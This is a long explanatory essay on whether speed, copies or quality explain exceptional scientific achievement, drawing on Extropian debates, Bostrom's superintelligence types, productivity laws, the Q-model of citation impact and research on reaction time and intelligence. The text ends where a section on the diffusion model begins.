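# What exceptional scientific achievement is made of, and which parts faster computation could reproduce

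## Whether a faster ordinary mind could match a great scientist

Exceptional scientific achievement is scientific work whose quantity or influence far exceeds that of most trained scientists' work. The term describes results, not the kind of person who produces them. A small minority of researchers produces a large share of such work. They may differ from other scientists in speed of thought, general intelligence, breadth of knowledge, skill at recasting problems, judgement about which problems deserve the effort (often called research taste), intellectual style, or persistence. They may also have been luckier or made more attempts. Engineers know how to make a program run faster and how to run more copies of it, so it matters in practice which of these advantages speed and numbers could supply.

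Some of the terms need pinning down. Processing speed is how quickly a person completes elementary mental operations, such as pressing a key when a light comes on. General intelligence, or g, is a statistical factor: people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on the others, and g accounts for those positive correlations. An IQ score is an estimate of g. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so that a score of 130 puts someone in roughly the top 2%. (Since IQ is in effect a rank within a population, the scale has no obvious reading for a mind that runs a million times faster than everybody else's.)

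Problem representation is the form in which someone states a problem and holds it in mind. It determines which steps are available and how long the search for a solution takes. Suppose the organiser of a knockout tournament with 128 players wants to know how many matches to schedule. She could add up the matches in each round, 64 plus 32 plus 16 and so on down to the final. Or she could notice that each match eliminates one player and that 127 players must be eliminated. Both methods give 127, but the second takes one step, and would still take one step with a million players.

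### The argument on the Extropians list

The question of whether speed could stand in for genius came up repeatedly among the Extropians, whom *A Double Feature on the Extropians* describes as an online group of techno-optimist, transhumanist libertarians active in the 1990s. In September 1996 members of their mailing list were arguing about whether minds able to redesign their own hardware would shoot up in intelligence. Hanson (1996), in *What is Intelligence?*, asked the others where they thought intelligence resided. If a sped-up brain is just a faster brain of the same intelligence, and a brain with better concepts is just one that knows more, then people who expect an explosion must have some further, central quality in mind. Robin Hanson, an economist, was not convinced that there is one. Perhaps what makes people smart is mostly what they know and how fast they think. In that case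 redesigned hardware would bring one big jump in speed, followed by diminishing returns as the easy speed-ups ran out. (The suggestion was a tentative one, with four maybes in a single paragraph.)

Clemmensen (1996), replying the next day, thought that intelligence has many components and that the interaction between speed and knowledge is probably an important one in itself. This seems right, if incomplete, since speed is more useful to someone who has a lot of knowledge to search through.

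A day later Hanson tried again, this time considering the intelligence of the whole world economy and tracing it to population, the raw speed of brains, and knowledge. Hanson expected the next big change to come from uploads, which are software copies of human brains. Uploads might run fast, but Hanson put more weight on being able to copy them with their knowledge already inside, because the cost of filling new brains with knowledge is now the main limit on growth. This is a good answer to how much research a society gets done, but it does not settle whether any one of those brains, given long enough to think, would come up with relativity.

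The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, asked whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if it were sped up enough, and whether a dog's brain would. The dog example comes from Vinge (1993), who asked in *Technological Singularity* whether a thousand years of accelerated dog life would add up to any human insight. Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, which would involve more than clock speed.

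Hal Finney thought that neither a dog nor an average person could become a genius just by thinking faster or longer. Finney (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, recalled arguing the year before that an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long and hard they thought. Finney had also proposed testing this by giving an average person unlimited time to solve hard problems from the tests of Mensa, the high-IQ society. The only difficulty Finney mentioned was cheating. A bigger one is that whoever wrote the puzzle has already chosen how to represent the problem and made sure it has an answer, and Einstein had neither advantage. Failure on the untimed puzzles would therefore support Finney's view, but success would show rather little about whether an average person could discover relativity.

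Anders Sandberg (1997) put the same view in more general terms. He distinguished qualitative intelligence, the ability to find good solutions, from quantitative intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given period. He argued that speeding up a mind raises only the second, and that an uploaded dog would remain a dog even if it lived for millennia. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) used the example of a fast-thinking dog to argue against runaway machine intelligence, and added that human intelligence also depends on many years of experience and training.

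The dog carries less weight than its popularity suggests. It establishes that there are some gaps that speed doesn't close. But an ordinary physicist can follow general relativity once somebody has explained it, and a dog can't, so the gap between the physicist and Einstein may be of another sort entirely. (Training is also a poor example of something that speed cannot supply, since a fast mind with access to books gets through its training faster too.)

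The physicist David Deutsch holds that the human case is different. According to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the idea, he claims that humans can explain anything that can be explained. If so, nothing in an average person's makeup would prevent them from coming up with relativity. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch attributed even large differences in what people can do to software, by which he means roughly what they have learned and how they think, rather than to the brain's hardware. A commenter in the online discussion objected that people have finite memories and cannot wipe and reload their brains, so quantitative limits become qualitative ones in practice. Even if Deutsch is right, speed may not be enough, because someone who lacks the right mental software would have to acquire it, and extra time gives them the chance but doesn't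 guarantee success.

### Simulating a genius by hand

Bostrom gave an argument that a fast enough ordinary mind could match a great scientist. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to simple rules, and it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. A person of normal intelligence can follow the same rules by hand, given enough scrap paper, time and patience. Bostrom assumed that whatever a brain or a superintelligence does is computable. On that assumption, a person who worked fast enough and followed the right program could produce everything a superintelligence produces.

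Dogs could also match a great scientist. Bostrom proposed training twenty poodles to answer coloured lights by pushing with a paw. Their uploaded brains would then run up and down a virtual tape, and a majority vote would correct the mistakes of any poodle that got bored.

The replies all made the same objection. Yudkowsky (1997) answered that the program is the superintelligent thing, whoever or whatever carries out its steps. Finney agreed, and pointed to the debate over John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. Searle's opponents reply that any understanding belongs to the whole system and not to the person inside, and Finney likewise attributed the intelligence to the entity that the humans or dogs simulate. Finney also complained that the recipe assumes what it is supposed to produce. Somebody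 has to write the superintelligent program first, and once it exists there are much better machines to run it on.

Finney then rephrased the question to close the loophole. He asked whether a person would be a superintelligence "simply in terms of applying his own native reasoning powers" if a genie sped up his mind a million-fold.

In a reply the next day, Bostrom (1997) conceded that only the whole system would be superintelligent, but still answered yes to the million-fold case, provided that the person had learned a "universal intelligence algorithm". Bostrom thought such an algorithm might fit on the back of an envelope, and gave the example of simulating evolution on the early Earth until it produced something clever, but also described these algorithms as so inefficient that they were practically useless.

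Those two statements are hard to reconcile, as some rough arithmetic shows. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second. A generous estimate for a person working on paper is one operation per second, which a million-fold speed-up would raise to 10^6. At that rate, simulating one second of brain activity would take at least 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, and simulating evolution would take incomparably longer. The simulation argument is sound given unlimited time, but a million-fold speed-up falls far short of that. Bostrom's yes also depends on the lesson in algorithms, which Finney's wording had excluded.

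### Ordinary geniuses and magicians

The mathematician Mark Kac thought that some great scientists were further out of reach than others. In his autobiography *Enigmas of Chance* (excerpted in *GeniusAndComplexity*, 1999), he divides geniuses into the "ordinary" and the "magicians". The rest of us would be just as good as an ordinary genius "if we were only many times better", and once we understand what such a person did, we feel sure that we could have done it too. With a magician, even after we understand the result, "the process by which they have done it is completely dark". Kac adds that magicians seldom have students because nobody can emulate them. His example was the physicist Richard Feynman, whom he called "a magician of the highest caliber" (quoted in *Richard P. Feynman*, The New York Review of Books).

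Kac also places the magicians in "the orthogonal complement of where we are". The phrase is a mathematician's joke, but it has a precise meaning. If ordinary abilities are arrows lying in a flat plane, the orthogonal complement is the set of arrows at right angles to that plane. Stretching an arrow in the plane by a factor of a million, or adding a million such arrows together, gives another arrow in the plane, and its component in the magician's direction is still zero.

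Taken literally, the distinction between an ordinary genius and a magician implies that more speed, or more minds, should be enough to match the ordinary genius, who is only "many times better" than other people. Matching a magician would require changing what the mind can do.

It is unclear how many scientists belong in the second group. Kac was reporting an impression, and onlookers' inability to see how a result came about is weak evidence that it came about in an unusual way. The New York Review of Books tells of colleagues who brought Feynman a new result after perhaps months of calculation, only to find that he already had it, along with a more sweeping one, in a file drawer. This looks like magic to the colleagues, but somebody who was simply many times better would also be expected to have a drawer full of finished, unpublished calculations. If a program tried a million approaches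 and printed only the one that worked, onlookers would be just as unable to see how it found the result. *GeniusAndComplexity* also raises the possibility that magicians rely on nonverbal ways of thinking that they can't explain but that other people could learn.

The same page also raises an opposing doubt, which applies even to ordinary geniuses. Some of the processes beneath conscious thought may grow exponentially harder with the size of the problem, in which case a faster clock would never get through them in a practical time. Suppose that each step towards a solution offers ten options. Trying every path of n steps takes 10^n attempts, so a mind that runs a million times faster can search just six steps deeper. If a better representation leaves only two options to try at each step, a search of twenty steps shrinks from 10^20 paths to 2^20, or about a million. In this toy case, changing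 the representation helps as much as running nearly a hundred trillion times faster. Real problems are rarely so tidy, but the example shows why "many times better" can be misleading, since even an enormous increase in speed may add very little depth to a search.

### Speed, copies and quality

Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways a mind could exceed a human one. As the reading-group post *Superintelligence 5* summarises them, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on tasks that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, without necessarily being faster at the rest. The post compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

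Three plainer terms make the same distinctions for research. Serial speed is how many steps that depend on one another a mind completes in a given time. Copies are additional minds of the same ability working at the same time. A quality gain is an improvement in what a mind can do.

Speed and copies are not interchangeable. Someone who runs at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people looking for it in parallel find it only a bit sooner. The post infers that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable collective can do, at least as well. It considers one exception, which is that groups bring together different knowledge and approaches, and largely dismisses it, since a single fast mind could try different approaches at different times. Whether it would try them is less clear. (Exact copies of one physicist don't have this advantage either, at least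 at first, since they all start out with the same blind spots.)

Bostrom also distinguishes what each form can do directly from what it can do indirectly. Any of the three might eventually build the other two, so all three may be able to achieve the same things indirectly. So even if Finney's sped-up average person never saw how to get to relativity, they might, with enough subjective centuries, work out how to build a mind that could. In a piece for Edge, Bostrom estimated that artificial neurons could be about a million times faster than biological ones, but thought that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter even more, though their effects were harder to predict.

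The computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguishes speed from intelligence at the scale of a whole society. He defines a speed explosion as a rapid increase in computational resources, and an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase in intelligence to far beyond the human level. A famous argument for runaway progress, which Hutter quotes in Yudkowsky's version, concerns only the speed explosion. Its premise is that computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once AIs do the work, and run on the computers they improve, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, and the next takes six months. These intervals (2 + 1 + 1/2 + ...) add up to four years, so speed goes to infinity within that time. The argument doesn't require any of the AIs to have better ideas than a human engineer would have had.

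Hutter suggests that if everything in a virtual society speeds up uniformly, its inhabitants may not notice an explosion. An earlier post on the Extropians list, *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, made much the same point. If everyone thinks and lives ten times as fast, progress may be ten times faster by the clock but no faster in the time people experience. An outside observer would count ten times as many discoveries per calendar year, even if nobody in the society had become able to solve problems that were beyond them before.

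## How separate abilities, attempts and luck combine into output

A few scientists publish a great deal and most publish very little. In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists listed in *Chemical Abstracts* between 1907 and 1916, along with the contributions of physicists in a history of their subject. About 60% of these authors had made just one contribution, according to Coile (1977), in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, and the number who had made n contributions was about 1/n² of the number who had made one. So for every hundred authors with a single paper there should be 25 with two papers, four with five, and one with ten. (The general form is 1/n^a, and Black (2004), in *Lotka's law*, notes that a is often close to 2.)

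Lotka's sample contained about 6,900 chemists. Gilman (1991), in *Research Management Today*, notes that one of them wrote 100 papers in the ten years and another was an author of 340, presumably with many helpers. Even so, the inverse-square law overestimates the number of very prolific chemists. It predicts that about fifty in a sample of this size would average at least six papers a year, but Gilman counts only seven. According to *How much do people differ in productivity?*, an informal review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, power laws such as Lotka's are hard to tell apart from log-normal distributions, and the log-normal usually fits better.

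The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a related rule, that about √K of the K contributors to a field produce half of the contributions. That means ten people in a field of 100, and a hundred people, or 1%, in a field of 10,000. By either law, a small minority of the chemists would have written half of the papers. That minority is the top 83 authors under Price's law and the top 300 or so under Lotka's law, if Lotka's stops at 340 papers.

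Lotka's chemists worked in many kinds of places, so some of the spread in their output could come from jobs that left no time for research. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, compared people within individual laboratories and found that some published at least fifty times as fast as others. At Los Alamos, a group of 161 researchers published 258 papers in four years, but more than a third of the group published nothing.

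A bell curve cannot easily produce a spread like that. Suppose that researchers' working speeds follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15% of the mean. Somebody five standard deviations above the mean, which is about one person in 3.5 million, would then work just 1.75 times as fast as average. Somebody working at fifty times the average would be more than 300 standard deviations out. (Widening the curve doesn't help, because a wide enough bell curve gives a lot of people negative output.)

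### Multiplying small advantages

The product of many independent factors is roughly log-normal, with a long tail to the right. This is because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. For example, eight independent factors might each vary modestly, with about two thirds of people within roughly a quarter of the typical value (a log standard deviation of 0.25). In a laboratory of 350 people, the highest and lowest values of any single factor would then differ about fourfold, while the highest and lowest products would differ about fiftyfold.

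Shockley suggested eight such factors. The ecologist who wrote the blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers* presents them as hurdles that every paper has to clear. The scientist has to:

1. think of a good problem
2. be able to work on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write it up
5. write well enough
6. make good use of criticism
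7. be determined enough to submit the paper
8. persist with any changes the journal wants

Someone who is 50% better than average at all eight items on the list produces 1.5^8, or about 26 times, the average output. The ecologist was struck by how much of the list is about coping with rejection. Having ideas, the part that outsiders associate with great scientists, is only one of the eight items. Speed of thought isn't named, though it presumably helps with several of them.

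A 26-fold advantage is rarer than the example suggests. If the factors are independent and vary as modestly as assumed above, about one person in 17 billion is at least 50% better than average on every one of them. People can also reach the same product by being outstanding on some factors and merely good on others, and counting every such combination, about one person in 450,000 does. But the factors may not be independent. If a single underlying trait drove all eight up and down together, anyone who was 50% better than average on one would be 50% better on the rest, and about one person in twenty would have the 26-fold advantage. Its rarity therefore depends almost entirely on how strongly the factors are correlated. A trait that affects all eight factors would also matter far more than a trait that affects only one.

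The psychologist Arthur Jensen proposed a shorter product, in which genius is high ability times high productivity times high creativity. By ability he meant mainly g, and by productivity something like the mental energy that keeps people working obsessively at a subject. He took each ingredient to be normally distributed and achievement to be highly skewed. In support, he noted that counts of publications, patents and musical compositions are all skewed in the same way, and that taking logarithms makes them roughly normal. This is good evidence for some sort of multiplication, but not for which factors are multiplied, whether there are three or eight.

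The physicist Clarence Zener tried to work out the number of factors from the shape of the curve. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) assumes that each factor is equally likely to take any value from zero to some maximum. The average value of a factor is then half its maximum, so when n independent factors are multiplied together, the maximum output is 2^n times the average. Three factors fitted Shockley's data well. For Los Alamos, they imply a maximum of about 13 papers in four years, eight times the average. They also imply that about 37% of the staff would have an expected output below half a paper, which is consistent with the third or more who published nothing. The result pleased Zener, who had told students for years that research takes curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour, but any other three factors would have fitted equally well.

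Processes other than multiplication could also generate such a curve. One example is drawing balls of several colours from an urn and putting each one back with another of the same colour. Whichever colour gets ahead early tends to stay ahead, even though the colours don't differ in any way that matters. Early success in science may work like this, since it brings grants, students and attention that help produce the next success. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, and several commenters on the ecologist's post thought it a better explanation than Shockley's hurdles. The ecologist replied that they might well be right, but that the hurdles were more hopeful.

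### Where speed enters the product

If output is the product of several factors, a tenfold gain in one factor gives tenfold output, whatever the other factors are. This rule doesn't apply directly to speed. A scientist who did everything ten times as fast, including finding problems, working on them, writing them up and making revisions, would finish ten times as many papers in a year. Multiplying together a tenfold gain for each of those four stages would wrongly give 10,000 times as many.

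The mistake is to treat Shockley's factors as speeds. Most of them make better sense as chances of getting past a stage, which is how the hurdle version treats them. Speed then comes in separately, as the number of attempts that a person makes in a year:

papers per year = attempts per year × p₁ × p₂ × ... × p₈

Speed appears once in this formula, so a scientist who worked ten times as fast would produce ten times as many papers of the same kind.

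A fast scientist could also use the extra time to make each attempt more carefully, which would raise some of the probabilities, but none can go above 1. Suppose that an average scientist has a two-thirds chance of clearing each hurdle, and so completes about 4% of attempts. Someone 50% better at every hurdle would never fail, and would have the full 26-fold advantage of Shockley's example. More care or skill at these hurdles couldn't increase that advantage, but more attempts could. Hurdles that led to better papers would also help, though this formula doesn't count that benefit.

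If any probability in the chain is zero, no number of extra attempts will produce a success. Finney's average person, who never arrives at relativity however long they think, has a zero somewhere in the chain. A probability of one in a million is different, because a million-fold speed-up would produce about one success in the time an ordinary attempt takes. Over a human lifetime the two cases look the same from the outside, so we can't tell which applies to average people from the fact that they don't discover relativity.

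When a task has many steps that must all go right, small differences in reliability lead to large differences in output. 80,000 Hours describes a model of this called o-ring production, after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If a proof takes 100 steps, someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will get 37% of such proofs right, while someone who gets each step right 95% of the time will get only 0.6% right. The second person can catch up by working about sixty times as fast, provided they can tell which attempts succeeded. Otherwise, the extra speed mostly produces wrong proofs.

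Faster thinking helps even less if the slowest stage limits output. A laboratory that can think up fifty experiments a year, run ten and write up twenty will finish ten. If its members start thinking ten times as fast, they can think up 500 experiments a year but will still finish ten. Faster thinking raises output only if thinking is the slowest stage, and only until another stage becomes the slowest.

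When output is a pure product of several stages, a tenfold gain in one stage raises output tenfold, however good the other stages are. Such a product can produce a log-normal curve, so the curve isn't evidence of bottlenecks. The essay *Leaky Pipelines*, which discusses Shockley's model, treats it as evidence, arguing that once several stages have improved, whatever remains will hold everything up. That would follow if each stage had a limited capacity, or took a certain amount of time that nobody could shorten (the case covered by Amdahl's law, a formula from computing). Real research surely has limits of this kind.

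If output were instead the sum of eight equal contributions, a tenfold gain in one of them, such as speed, would roughly double the total, from 8 units to 17. However, a sum of normally distributed abilities has a thin-tailed distribution, so the fiftyfold differences Shockley reported count against an additive model.

The factors don't all have to belong to one person. Commenters on the ecologist's post pointed out that someone who is bad at writing up research can look for a collaborator who is good at it, so one person's near-zero ability needn't make the work fail. Collaboration would relieve a bottleneck in much the same way.

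### Luck and the Q-model

So far every paper has counted the same, but Einstein is remembered for the influence of his papers, not their number. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) studied influence in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. Their main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals over at least twenty years, and they measured each paper's impact by its citations in the ten years after publication.

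Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most-cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in their list of papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn did his prizewinning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Physicists' most-cited papers tend to appear in the first twenty years of a career because that is when physicists publish the most. The pattern remained when the team shuffled the citations at random among each person's papers, so there is no sign that physicists have better ideas in those years.

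Even if the timing of a physicist's biggest hit is random, its size doesn't seem to be luck alone. In the simplest model, every physicist draws the impact of every paper from the same distribution, and the prolific ones do best because they get more draws. This model failed because people with one very highly cited paper tended to have well-cited papers in general, and the size of the biggest hit didn't grow with the number of papers as the model predicts.

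Sinatra and colleagues therefore gave each physicist a personal factor, Q, which stays constant over a career. The impact of a paper is then

impact = Q × p

where p is the luck of the particular project, which everybody draws from the same distribution. To estimate someone's Q, they averaged the logarithms of the person's citation counts and subtracted the average logarithm of p. Because of the logarithms, a single enormous hit hardly moves the estimate. Q also seems to be stable. Among 823 physicists with at least fifty papers, 95% had no more difference between the first and second halves of their careers than chance would produce.

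The fitted variances, in logarithms, were 0.93 for luck, 0.21 for Q and 0.33 for the number of papers. So luck makes up about 82% of the variation in the (log) impact of a single paper, and Q the other 18%. One standard deviation of good luck multiplies a paper's citations by 2.6, and one standard deviation of Q multiplies them by 1.6. But the luck averages out over a career, while Q doesn't. For people with fifty papers each, Q accounts for more than 90% of the variation in how well their typical paper does. Whether success in science is mostly luck therefore depends on whether one means a paper or a career. (Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as only slightly associated with productivity. Their own figures give a correlation of 0.34, which seems a bit more than slight.)

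"Luck" is also too narrow a name for p, which covers everything that varies among a person's papers. If a physicist makes one inspired choice of problem, it counts toward p, whereas reliably making such choices counts toward Q.

Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, applied the same model to 28 creative fields, from hip-hop to theoretical computer science, and found that luck accounted for 51% to 56% of the variation in each. The figure for physicists was much higher, at 82%, probably because of who was sampled. All 2,887 physicists had lasted twenty years in a competitive profession, which narrows the range of Q, whereas Janosov and colleagues compiled records for 1.2 million scientists. Some of the variation in Q that they measured may also be luck, which doesn't average out over a short career.

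The random timing of hits is a version of what the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton calls the equal-odds rule. Each work a person produces has about the same chance of succeeding, so the number of successes is roughly proportional to the number of works. Under this rule, a scientist who worked twice as fast without getting worse would have twice as many hits. In the Q-model, the odds are equal within a career but differ between people, since a high-Q physicist has better odds with every paper.

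The odds of a hit aren't perfectly equal within a career either. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) covered 20,040 scientists and found that a scientist's two highest-impact papers were 1.57 times as likely to come back to back as they would be by chance. To explain this, the researchers fitted a model in which the typical impact of a person's work rises for a while and then drops back. About 90% of scientists had at least one hot streak, most of those had just one, and a streak typically lasted 3.7 years. It could begin at any point in the sequence of papers, which is why the single biggest hit still looks randomly placed. Scientists didn't publish more during a streak, but their papers did better, which a theory based on volume can't easily explain. The data don't show what caused the improvement.

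### More attempts against better ones

The Q-model can be used to compare speed, which increases the number of attempts, with a quality gain, which raises Q. Suppose that luck is log-normal with a log standard deviation of 1, very close to the value for the physicists. The best of 100 attempts will then typically be about 12 times as good as a middling one, and the best of 10,000 about 45 times as good. So making a hundred times as many attempts improves the best result about fourfold, the same improvement as raising Q fourfold and still making 100 attempts.

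A fourfold rise in Q is not a small thing. It is the difference between a middling physicist in the sample and roughly the best one in 800. But it is the kind of difference that exists between people, and matching it takes a hundredfold speed-up. The returns also diminish. Going from 10,000 attempts to a million improves the best result less than threefold, and a full million-fold increase, from 100 attempts to 100 million, improves it about 25-fold. The total number of decent results does rise a million-fold, which is plenty if what one wants is a lot of decent results. (The same arithmetic applies when an AI model makes many attempts at one problem and keeps the best.)

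These figures depend heavily on the shape of the tail. If luck followed a power law in which the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x², a hundred times as many attempts would improve the best result tenfold. If the chance fell as 1/x, the best result would improve a hundredfold, and increasing speed would help as much as increasing Q by the same factor. Power laws and log-normals are hard to tell apart in ordinary data, so nobody should be very confident about how much a vast number of attempts would achieve.

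Sinatra and colleagues estimate that a physicist with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers for the best of them to collect 30 citations, while a physicist with a Q of 10 can expect 250 citations for the best of 100. Doubling the number of papers adds seven citations to the first physicist's best paper and more than fifty to the second's. Sinatra and colleagues conclude that low-Q scientists are very unlikely to get lucky. In proportion, though, doubling the number of papers helps both physicists about equally, and only by a bit over 20%.

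Extrapolating the fitted log-normal suggests that the low-Q physicist would need about 400,000 papers, some 4,000 times as many, to match the other's 250 citations. No human could write that many, but a mind running a million times as fast easily could. The Q-model more or less assumes that speed can make up for genius, so this result is weak support for that view. Luck has no upper limit in the model, so a person with any Q at all will eventually hit on any result, which leaves no room for Kac's magicians. The physicists who supplied the data wrote only tens or hundreds of papers each, so their careers can't show whether the next 399,900 would contain the masterpiece.

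Somebody would also have to notice the best paper. Human scientists write few enough papers that colleagues can read them and cite the good ones. If a single author wrote 400,000 papers, most of them mediocre, finding the best would itself be a research problem.

Gilman's experience in industry shows roughly how much sorting is involved. At a materials research centre he ran for Allied Chemical, a staff of about 75 produced some 10,000 casual ideas over a decade. These led to about 1,000 written invention memos, 100 patent applications, 10 commercially significant inventions and one important enough to change an industry. Gilman calls this the "rule of tens", but admits that the real numbers were less neat and that the factor between stages might be nearer eight.

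Ten thousand ideas in ten years comes to about 13 a year for each member of staff. A faster mind could have far more. If the proportions held, a million ideas would contain a hundred industry-changing inventions, but people would first have to write 100,000 memos and file 10,000 patent applications. Better judgement at the start would save nearly all of that work, because the staff could go straight to the one idea in 10,000 that mattered. But this kind of judgement can't add a second great idea to a set that contains only one, so to get another the centre would need either more ideas or better ones.

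### What Q measures

Mikhail Simkin, an engineer who studies citations and fame, doubts that Q has much to do with ability. Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, reconstructed from the published graphs that the physicists' sample contained 25 Nobel laureates. Only five of them were among the 25 people with the highest Q, where a perfect guide would have placed all 25, and the person with the highest Q had no Nobel Prize. The correlation between being in the top 25 and having the prize was 0.19. Simkin compared this with the correlation between how many ratings a work attracts and how highly people rate it, which is 0.02 for books and 0.15 for films. He concluded that a high Q looks more like skill at marketing.

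The correlation of 0.19 is weaker evidence against Q than it looks. The top 25 included five laureates, more than twenty times the roughly 0.2 expected by chance. Correlations between two yes-or-no labels also come out low when both labels are rare, even if the underlying qualities are fairly closely related. Simkin came to accept something like this. In *The correlation coefficient between citation metrics and winning a Nobel or Abel* (2021), he instead assumed that the Nobel committee ranks every physicist on a continuous scale and gives prizes to those at the top. He found that a correlation of 0.65 between that scale and Q best explained the ranks of the 25 laureates, with a 95% range of 0.54 to 0.74.

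On that estimate, Q and the committee's opinion share about 42% of their variance. Simkin still considers this a defeat for Q, since more than half of Q's variance would then be unrelated to talent. That argument treats the committee's judgement as the true measure of talent. The correlation between Q and talent could be higher than 0.65 if the committee makes mistakes, or lower if the committee is swayed by fame. The critics have a better example in mathematics. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, is not on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists that Simkin checked, and neither are most winners of the Abel Prize.

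Sinatra and colleagues say that nobody knows how Q depends on education, institution, gender or the size of a field, and that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected such things instead of ability. A physicist's Q of 10 may therefore partly reflect a job at a prestigious university such as Princeton. This matters for any comparison between speed and quality, because improving a program's reasoning would do little to raise its Q if Q mostly measures institutional reputation.

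Software offers a check from outside academia. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, measured the impact of programmers' contributions by how many other software packages came to depend on them. In about 14,000 careers, the biggest hit again came at a nearly random point, slightly more often among the early works. They also asked why one success predicts another. A permanent personal factor should keep even widely separated works similar in impact, while momentum from a recent success should fade as the works get further apart. In their main analysis, the permanent factor accounted for only about a fifth of the persistence. This estimate is the weakest part of the study, because when they left out a period with missing records, it rose to about a third in one half of the data and to all of the persistence in the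 other. Still, the result suggests that some of what looks like a stable Q in a physicist's career could be momentum.

Ibrahim and Zaki also compared the same programmers before and after generative AI tools arrived. They cite an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 56% faster, so this comparison is about the closest the career data come to testing what happens when people speed up. The weight of the stable factor rose a little, by about as much as it had for an earlier group who had only grown older. The difference between the two increases was 0.03, with a 95% range from −0.22 to +0.23, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. Ibrahim and Zaki couldn't see who was using the tools. The comparison also measured only how success is divided between people, so it would have shown no change if the tools had made every programmer ten times as productive.

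## Processing speed and how it relates to intelligence

In the formula for papers per year, speed raises the number of attempts but does not change the chance of clearing each hurdle. That may be too simple, because people who react quickly also tend to score higher on intelligence tests. If quickness is part of what makes them intelligent, a faster mind might also be more likely to clear each hurdle.

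### Ways of measuring mental speed

The most basic measure of processing speed is simple reaction time, the time a person takes to respond when there is only one possible signal and one possible response. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, tested 2,196 people from the Glasgow area using a box with a small screen and five buttons. For simple reaction time, people rested a finger on the middle button and pressed it whenever a zero appeared. For choice reaction time, they rested two fingers of each hand on the other four buttons and pressed the one that matched the number on the screen. Thirty-year-olds averaged 290 milliseconds in the first task and 539 in the second.

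Both figures include the time to move a finger. *A Differential–Developmental Model (DDM)* describes a device that timed the movement separately, used by Arthur Jensen, the psychologist who treated genius as a product of three ingredients.

Inspection time doesn't depend on how fast a person can move their hand. A screen shows two lines for a fraction of a second and then covers them, and the person says which was longer, taking as long as they like to answer. Their inspection time is the shortest exposure at which they are reliably right. Its link with intelligence is less consistent. *Characterising and differentiating cognitive and motor speed in older adults* mentions one study in which inspection time correlated with general mental ability but, unlike reaction time, not with intelligence in childhood.

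Researchers can also time the brain's responses with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records voltages at the scalp. Averaging the recordings over many trials shows a series of peaks after the stimulus. A peak's latency is the time between the stimulus and the peak. Early peaks reflect sensory processing. The third positive peak, P3, comes later, when the brain is evaluating the stimulus and updating memory.

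### How closely speed and intelligence go together

In Der and Deary's data, simple reaction time correlated with scores on a general intelligence test at −0.27 among 30-year-olds and −0.32 among 69-year-olds. For four-choice reaction time, the correlations were −0.44 and −0.53. The correlations are negative because shorter times go with higher scores. Simple reaction time accounts for 7% to 10% of the variance in scores, and four-choice reaction time for 19% to 28%. A review of fifty years of research, which Der and Deary cite, found somewhat weaker correlations, from −0.22 for simple reaction time to −0.40 with eight choices. Schubert et al. (2022) report that processing speed and intelligence usually share up to 10% of their variance, or 20% to 50% when researchers combine a broad battery of tasks.

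Some of the overlap comes from the tests. Der and Deary's participants had ten minutes for 65 questions, so quick people could get through more of them. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* reviews evidence that a time limit makes mental speed count for more in reasoning scores. Measurement error has the opposite effect, lowering the correlations, especially for simple reaction time, which is the noisier of the two measures. Correcting for this error among 50-year-olds raises the correlation from 0.30 to about 0.37 for simple reaction time and from 0.47 to about 0.49 for choice reaction time.

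Simple reaction time is a poor measure of differences among highly intelligent people. It was most strongly related to intelligence among people with low intelligence scores, whose times varied widely. High scorers were mostly quick, and nobody averaged much below 200 milliseconds. Simple reaction time is therefore unlikely to distinguish a good physicist from a great one.

Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn (2017), in *Is General Intelligence Little More Than the Speed of Higher-Order Processing?*, found a much closer link using brain waves. They recorded EEGs from 122 people during three kinds of task, in sessions months apart, and used a statistical model to isolate what stayed the same about each person. The latencies of the later peaks accounted for about 80% of the variance in general intelligence. This figure is for factors with most of the noise removed by the model, whereas earlier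 studies of raw latencies had found weak or moderate links. The early, sensory peaks came no sooner in more intelligent people, which suggests that their brains were not simply faster throughout.

### The diffusion model

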